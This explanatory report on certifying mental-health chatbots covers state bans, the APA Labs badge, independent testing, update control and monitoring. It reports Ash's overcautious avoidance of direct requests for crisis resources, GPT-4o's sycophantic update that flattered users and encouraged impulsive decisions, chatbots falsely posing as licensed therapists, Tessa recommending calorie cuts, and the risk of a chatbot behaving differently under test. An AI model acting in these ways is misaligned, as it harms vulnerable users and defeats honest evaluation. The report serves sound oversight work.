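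The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with no exemption for a chatbot with good trial results. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages that contain no therapeutic advice, and for some other support with the client's consent and the professional's review. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists bans in Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

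A ban on therapy, like the FDA's wellness policy, gives companies an incentive to drop the word "therapy". A developer that has run a careful trial and wants to say so may have to leave the Illinois market, while a less careful competitor with a "wellbeing companion" can stay. The ban may still protect people from products that impersonate clinicians. The researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

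### The federal position

The federal government has not decided what should replace this patchwork. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but they passed these laws anyway. A draft House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed a similar bill, a certificate that relied on one state's law could lose its legal basis.

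In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still setting out options for Congress, including features that encourage users to take breaks, limits on how companies process user data, and funding for long-term studies. Such studies are needed because most of what is known comes from short studies or from the companies. Federal oversight has also loosened in places. The FTC has withdrawn a policy that required health apps to warn users about data breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

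### What an APA Labs badge means

A company can also volunteer for an outside review. The best-known scheme for mental health apps is the Digital Badge, launched in August 2025 by APA Labs, a unit of the American Psychological Association's companion organisation. Its public library of approved products opened with six tools, including the conversational service Kai.ai and two tools from Calm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*.

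APA Labs runs the reviews with ORCHA, a company that evaluates health apps. They apply more than 450 criteria in six domains, which APA Labs' *Criteria* lists as context, scientific principles, regulation and safety, data protection, technical security, and usability. For products with AI, the reviewers also look at what the AI does, its safeguards, and the developer's evidence that both the model and the safeguards work.

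A product can earn bronze, silver or gold in each domain, and its lowest result becomes its overall badge. A company therefore can't make up for poor evidence with excellent encryption. To earn a badge in a domain, a product must meet 90% of the applicable criteria and every non-negotiable one, according to APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ's)*. If a domain had 75 applicable criteria, the product could miss up to seven. Users would benefit from seeing which criteria a product missed, because the significance of the failures depends on which ones they are.

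The review takes about 30 days. Assessors read the developer's documents, then use the product to look for bugs and check whether its data collection matches its privacy policy. But the same FAQ states that APA Labs "has not independently tested the product" and cannot validate its claims. Both statements can be true if ORCHA's assessors do the practical work and APA Labs reviews their findings. A check for bugs is very different from 299 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The safety criteria include emergency contact information or risk disclaimers, which an assessor can find without starting a conversation. APA Labs' public description gives no maximum rate of missed disclosures.

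Companies pay for the evaluation, and Tanya Carlson, who runs APA Labs, said in an interview with Spichak (2026), in *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*, that she did not believe any applicant had ultimately failed to earn a badge. Applicants get a list of their shortcomings and can fix them before the result becomes public. Carlson counts this as a success, and users do benefit if companies really do close security holes and improve their evidence. But if every applicant eventually passes, users can't tell from the badge which products were unsafe to begin with. Publishing each product's first result alongside its final one would help.

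Carlson says the badge is not an endorsement, an accreditation or a certification. Yet the introduction to the same interview describes the programme as a way for companies to "earn certification", and users will probably make the same mistake. Kai.ai advertises its gold badge in the press release *Kai Earns Gold APA Labs Digital Badge*. In the library, APA Labs warns that even well-evaluated AI can make mistakes and that users should seek professional support when the stakes are high, but a person who sees only the gold badge in an advertisement will miss that warning.

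MindApps.org, a database from digital psychiatry researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gives apps no overall grade. Reviewers answer a fixed set of questions about each app, for instance about its privacy policy and supporting studies, and users filter the apps by what matters to them. This avoids the risk that users will misread a gold badge, but they have to do more of the evaluation themselves. Like the badge, the database is better at describing an app than at measuring how often it fails in a crisis. Spichak also mentions MindBench.ai, which audits AI systems.

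### Who should certify

Many of the people who know how to test these chatbots also work in the industry. Spring Health co-led the development of VERA-MH and uses it to score its own product. K-Bench has authors at a company in the field. APA Labs offers developers advice, introductions to experts and feedback from psychologists, so it may help improve a product it later judges. These ties don't show that any result is wrong, and Spring Health published VERA-MH's code, which lets critics check it. But a benchmark's designers decide what counts as a failure, and a company can sincerely believe that what its own product does well is what matters most.

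Applicants normally pay for certification, as smoke alarm makers do, but a testing laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat got their pollution auditors. Plants in one group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. Chatbot developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the tester.

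The tester would then need access to the product. At the FDA's meeting, Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the agency to require evaluation interfaces, through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could simulate crises and help design the tests. Because the tests use simulated people, they don't expose any patient's data. Such an interface would have to give access to the product as deployed, not just the model. The company would also know which conversations were tests and could make the chatbot behave differently in them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A certifier could guard against this by running some of the conversations through ordinary paid accounts and comparing the results.

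Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how much of the testing should be independent. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted shared testing facilities and monitoring that involved bodies other than the manufacturer. Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson thought that models change too fast for this, and that developers must test continuously themselves while the FDA audits their process. Jacobson is right that a developer can test far more often than an outsider, but an auditor who only reads the developer's procedures would not notice that the developer's simulated users are too easy. A certifier could accept the developer's routine results if it also ran a smaller set of test conversations itself and kept them secret from the developer.

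Patricia Arean suggested that an outside body credential chatbots, as is done for clinicians in medicine. It would examine the development team, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep monitoring the chatbot after approving it. Professional organisations might do the licensing. They have the clinical knowledge, though some of their members may see chatbots as competitors.

### Could approval shield a company?

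Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous device, the company may use that authorisation to defend itself, and people who are harmed may find it harder to get compensation. This objection applies even if the certifier is perfectly independent.

The objection has a legal basis. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a medical device's safety, though it had earlier allowed claims over a device that reached the market through the weaker 510(k) route. A private certificate would not block such claims, but a company's lawyer would still show it to a jury, sometimes fairly, as proof that the company had been careful.

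A narrow certificate limits the problem. If it covers only crisis contacts, a company can't easily use it to defend a reply that named a lethal dose. Legislators could also specify that a certificate is evidence of care but never a bar to a lawsuit. Removing all legal benefit would probably be a mistake, because companies would have less reason to apply. Utah's defence is a reasonable compromise on this point, since it protects suppliers from one kind of allegation but doesn't affect negligence claims.

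The committee also discussed who should be liable when a tool causes harm. Jacobson thought that developers should bear the main responsibility when the harm is direct. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the technology, such as a clinic, and suggested risk models like those insurers use. Insurance could also help with certification, because an insurer that has to pay for failures has a financial reason to demand honest tests. It would need failure rates to set its prices, and hardly any existing standards provide them.

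### How the bars compare

| Bar | What is claimed | Who judges | What evidence | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device software standard (IEC 62304) | A controlled process governs the software | The manufacturer, then an auditor or regulator | Requirements and risk controls, each traced to a test | The manufacturer analyses the change and repeats the affected tests |
| Human factors test | Users can perform the critical tasks | The manufacturer, then the FDA if it reviews the device | At least 15 people from each user group | A new test if the change affects critical tasks |
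| Digital therapeutic | The product treats or manages a disorder | The FDA | Clinical data, usually from a controlled trial, plus special controls | A significant change may need a new FDA review |
| Wellness app | The product supports general wellbeing | The company | None about the product before sale | Nothing, if the claims and the risk stay within the policy |
| Advertising law | Whatever the advertisement promises | The FTC or a court, usually after publication | A reasonable basis, which for health benefits generally means trials | The claim must be true of the new version |
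| Utah defence | The supplier tested the chatbot and followed its filed policy | A court or state agency, once a case begins | A written policy, records, and tests against the risk of human therapy | Regular retesting, but filing a revised policy is optional |
| APA Labs badge | The product meets enough criteria in all six domains | APA Labs and ORCHA | Documents and a practical review | The company gives 10 days' notice, and a major change may put the badge under review |
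| Benchmark score | The model got a certain score on a set of test conversations | Whoever runs the test, often the developer | Simulated conversations, often with an LLM judge | The score describes the old version until somebody repeats the test |

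## Keeping a certificate valid when the model changes

A chatbot that passed its tests in January may be a different product by March. In two well-known cases, an update made a chatbot harmful.

### Tessa and GPT-4o

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, started out with good evidence. Researchers wrote its replies in advance. In a trial published in 2022, they randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa or a waiting list, and those who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered it to the public.

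In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In late May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had recommended weekly weigh-ins and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline on 30 May, saying that nobody had told it about the new feature and that it would not have approved the change. Cass said the contract covered it. The trial was still good evidence about the scripted Tessa, but the public was no longer using that version.

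OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and finished releasing the update on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up, and people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

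A rule requiring a retest after every update would at least have made somebody examine Tessa's new feature. It would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI would have repeated the same tests. So after each change, a developer also has to revisit the hazard analysis and work out what new kinds of failure the change could make more likely.

### A plan for product X

A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a manufacturer documents minor changes internally if they stay within the plan, and needs a "focused review" or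 a new submission if they don't.

A plan has three parts. The description lists the changes and their limits. The test protocol sets the tests, the pass marks and the steps for releasing an update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others, and for GPT-4o the combined effect was what mattered.

For product X, whose maker claims that it gives suicidal adults a crisis contact within two turns, a short plan might look like this.

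| Change | Description | Test protocol | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | A newer fixed version from the same supplier, with the same users, languages and intended use | All tests in full, with new vignettes and a fresh check of the LLM judge | May understand hints better, but may also flatter more or miss hints that the old version caught |
| New system prompt | Edits to tone, length or role, but not to the crisis instructions | Crisis-contact and over-escalation tests in full, plus 2,995 conversations about lethal doses | A warmer tone may keep users talking but make the chatbot less likely to ask about risk |
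| Change by the outside supplier | The supplier alters or retires the version that product X uses | With notice, the same tests as for a new version. Without notice, the company switches to a backup model that has already passed | The company cannot know what changed, so it assumes that anything may have |

A new model version needs a full retest because nobody can tell from the supplier's description which behaviours have changed. Changes to the filters, the memory or the reasoning setting also require one. A full retest includes about 30,000 conversations to support the limit of one in 10,000 on disclosing lethal doses. That is slightly more than K-Bench needed for all 125 of its configurations, so a small company could not do it for every edit to the system prompt. The shorter test in the table supports a limit of only one in 1,000, and the certificate should state that weaker limit until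 the company has completed all 30,000 conversations.

Some changes need much less. If the company corrects a phone number in the crisis-line lookup, somebody has to call the new number to check that it works. If it moves the crisis button, it has to watch people use the new screen. Other changes, such as opening product X to teenagers or adding generative replies to a scripted product as Cass did, are too large for any plan and require a new application.

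Frequent retests also give a failing product more chances to pass. If a company submits ten versions in a year that each fail in exactly 1% of conversations, the chance that at least one passes a test requiring 299 conversations without a failure is 40%. Requiring 528 lowers that chance to about 5%. The company has to compare each version with the original limit, not with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each add a barely noticeable 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate would raise it by one percentage point.

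The last row of the table depends on the company noticing the supplier's change. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough. Suppose product X is tested on 100 new at-risk conversations a night, normally fails 0.5% of them, and triggers an alarm at three failures. If a silent change raises the failure rate to 5%, the alarm has an 88% chance of going off the first night. If the rate only triples, to 1.5%, the chance is 19% a night, and detection takes about five nights on average. False alarms would occur about once in 70 nights. The company could also send the model a fixed set of prompts and watch for shifts in the wording of its replies, which might reveal a change before it causes any failures.

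### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 raises the same problem for all generative AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency distinguishes updates by the manufacturer, updates by an outside supplier, and ongoing evolution of the model. Its possible responses range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Hall Render notes that change control plans suit changes a manufacturer can define in advance, while generative AI may change in ways that are hard to specify. The plan for product X avoids part of this difficulty by defining the tests precisely and the model change only loosely.

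The FDA might expect manufacturers to repeat the benchmark periodically after release, using the pre-release result as a baseline. This makes versions easy to compare, but it can't reveal a failure that the benchmark doesn't cover. Independent clinicians might also review a sample of real conversations. They could find such failures, but in a random sample they would seldom see a person at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of them.

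The third proposal is to monitor for drift, a decline in performance over time that can happen even if nobody changes the product. For example, teenagers might adopt a new euphemism for suicide that an unchanged model takes literally. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under current quality rules a design change triggers testing after release, so drift alone may not. A certificate should therefore also require retests on fixed dates, with some newly written vignettes. If the safety classifier starts flagging a smaller share of conversations, such as 0.7% instead of 1%, that would be a reason to test sooner.

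The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. These agents would need their own evaluation, as an LLM judge does. Who should be responsible for the monitoring is also an open question. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate these products. When people use a chatbot alone at home, there is usually no clinician to share the job.

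The FDA is considering confidential master files to help manufacturers whose products use another company's model. OpenAI, for example, could send the agency a file describing a model's architecture, training data, known failure modes and safeguards, along with OpenAI's commitments to give notice of updates. With OpenAI's permission, the maker of a therapy app could then refer to the file in its FDA application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the app's maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

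Master files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Even if a file were complete, the app's maker would not learn which failures to design around unless the supplier shared that part directly. A private certifier would not see the file either. A contract that guarantees a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a list of known failures would be more useful to both.

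### Less testing before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in exchange for more monitoring. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, costs money before the company has any revenue, and can't reveal failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring continues as the product changes.

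Michael Abrams of Public Citizen rejected the idea at the FDA's November 2025 meeting. According to the FDA's minutes, he said that drift analysis belongs in premarket review, and that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He does not oppose monitoring, and Public Citizen has separately asked the FDA to require it for generative AI devices. Diana Zuckerman said at the same meeting that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Lenz adds that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

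A company can address Abrams's demand by testing how susceptible its chatbot is to drift, even though drift itself happens after release. It could give the chatbot slang that is newer than the model's training data. It could also run its last five updates through the proposed plan and show that the plan would have caught any that made the product worse.

A calculation supports Abrams on the failures that simulated users can reveal. Suppose a new version of product X mishandles 3% of at-risk conversations, three times the limit. It would almost certainly fail at least one of 299 test conversations, so a test before release would stop it. Suppose instead that the company skips that test and has clinicians read 100 at-risk conversations a week, raising an alarm at four failures. They would raise it in about 35% of weeks, or after nearly three weeks on average. If 1,000 people at risk use product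 X each week, it would have mishandled about 85 of their conversations by then.

Innolitics has the better argument about failures that the test conversations don't cover, such as missing a new euphemism. A clinician who reads real conversations might spot the problem in the first month. A certifier therefore needs both monitoring and the crisis tests.

### 20,000 conversations with Ash

Monitoring of the wellness app Ash is an unusually detailed example. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Ash has two safety layers. The chatbot can give crisis resources, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk.

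An LLM judge read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had also caught. Two psychologists read the other flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

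| Number of conversations | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| The classifier also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk in | 45 | 35 |
| The chatbot gave no crisis resources in | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting somebody but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources, and the user later thanked it. The researchers rightly counted all three as failures under the rule they had set, though a clinician might defend the last two.

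The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, which is the most useful result. Developers need this check before assuming that two safety layers fail independently. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered help. With only 80 cases, the chatbot's true miss rate in such conversations could be as high as 11%. The paper emphasises a lower figure of 0.38%, or three failures in 800 flagged conversations, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations.

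The judge might have overlooked some cases, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. With no misses in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which the chatbot fails to give needed crisis resources.

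That limit is a share of all conversations, and 594 of the 600 contained no risk to miss. A chatbot that ignored every disclosure would fail in only about 1% of conversations like these. Ash missed none of the six disclosures in the random sample, but six cases are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 39% at 95% confidence. To support the 99% claim with a random sample, clinicians would need 299 at-risk conversations without a miss, and would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find them.

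The pipeline's results make a miss rate as high as a third unlikely, since the judge and the classifier together found hundreds of apparent disclosures and only three went without resources. But the pipeline can't count disclosures that the judge missed. The judge caught all six in the random sample, but with only six cases, its own miss rate is just as uncertain.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped fund a fifth author's research. The authors report the misses, but the transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check them. All the users had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who refused.

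The same paper compares Ash with six general-purpose models on existing benchmarks. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, against 17% to 52% for the others. The researchers tested all seven models without a system prompt or product safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how Ash compares with ChatGPT as people use it. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2.

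Ash's caution also made it less helpful when it was asked for the best online resources for somebody with suicidal thoughts. It answered directly only 25% of the time, while the other models did so at least 74% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate of direct answers might reflect indiscriminate avoidance.

### Certifying in stages

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, propose a certificate whose scope widens as evidence accumulates and can be narrowed again. They observe that a reply that suits most people can harm someone who interprets it differently. If a user writes that a drug cartel is after them, advice to call the police or hide is sensible for most people, but it may reinforce the delusion of a user with paranoid schizophrenia. Since better training can't remove every such mismatch, they would certify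 a chatbot only for particular uses in particular groups.

One proposed scheme has four phases. In the first, a chatbot might support cognitive behavioural therapy for people with mild depression or anxiety, under close supervision. In the second, it would expand to similar groups, such as people who have both conditions, with new evidence each time. In the third, it would be used more widely, but only for the groups and uses already tested. The fourth phase never ends. During it, a substantial model update or a new use leads to re-evaluation, and evidence of harm can cancel part of the certificate, much as a medicine can lose an approved use.

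The proposal is conceptual and sets no sample sizes or pass marks. Garcia and colleagues also leave open how to evaluate and correct a model after it fails. A scheme that starts with a supervised pilot comes too late for ChatGPT, which people with every condition already use, but a certifier could still extend the certificate in stages. The certificate could first cover English-speaking adults who state suicidal intent, then coded hints of intent, and users with psychosis only after separate tests. If an update made the chatbot worse at recognising hints, the certifier could withdraw that part and leave the rest in force.

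### When to suspend

Everyone should know the triggers for suspending a certificate in advance, because a certifier that has to decide during a scandal will face pressure from the company and the press. A certifier might start with the following triggers.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The company makes a change outside the plan, or a test reveals an unannounced change | Suspend until the new configuration passes |
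| The product fails a scheduled retest | Suspend, and have the company restore the last version that passed |
| Clinicians find four failures among 100 at-risk conversations in a week | Review a second sample within days, and suspend if it confirms the problem |
| The product helps somebody plan a suicide | Investigate within a day, and suspend if other users face the same fault |
| The company stops providing monitoring data | Suspend after two weeks |
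| A new hazard appears that no test covers | Write a test, and suspend if the product has not passed it within 30 days |

With four failures as the threshold, a product that exactly meets the 1% limit would set off a false alarm about once a year, so a second sample is worth the short delay. A stricter rule that suspended a product after any single reply that helps with a suicide plan would keep every large product permanently suspended. At ChatGPT's scale, even a product within the limit of one in 10,000 could produce 120 such replies a week, while a small product with the same failure rate could go weeks without one. Each case still needs an investigation, because it may reveal a fault that the company can fix.

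A company should not automatically have to switch off its chatbot when the certificate is suspended. It would have to remove the mark and stop advertising the claim, and the certifier would publish the date of the suspension and the version affected. Users who rely on the chatbot could keep using an earlier version that passed, if one is available. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. A company that rents its model can do the same only if the supplier still offers the old version, so the contract should cover access to old versions too.

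### Who may read the conversations

Most of these triggers work without private data, but clinicians can't review real conversations without access to what people wrote at their worst moments. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, because a man who mentions his lost job, his drinking and his sister's Sunday visits may be recognisable to anyone who knows him. Garcia and colleagues also warn that constant monitoring can distress some patients, especially those with paranoid symptoms.

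Slingshot AI's researchers used only conversations from users who had agreed to share them. This respects users' wishes but can distort the result. Suppose 40% of at-risk users agree, and the chatbot misses 1% of their disclosures but 3% of disclosures from those who refuse, perhaps because those users are more guarded. The true miss rate is then 2.2%, but an audit of only the users who agreed would find 1%.

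An outside auditor could narrow this gap by running its own judge over all conversations on the company's servers and exporting only counts, such as how often the chatbot gave no crisis resources after a flagged message. Clinicians would read full text only from users who had consented, in a secure room or on a locked-down computer. If the counts for these users differed sharply from those for everyone else, the auditor would know not to generalise from the consenting users. Even automatic screening uses sensitive data, so the company would need a legal basis for it and should tell users about it plainly before they start typing.
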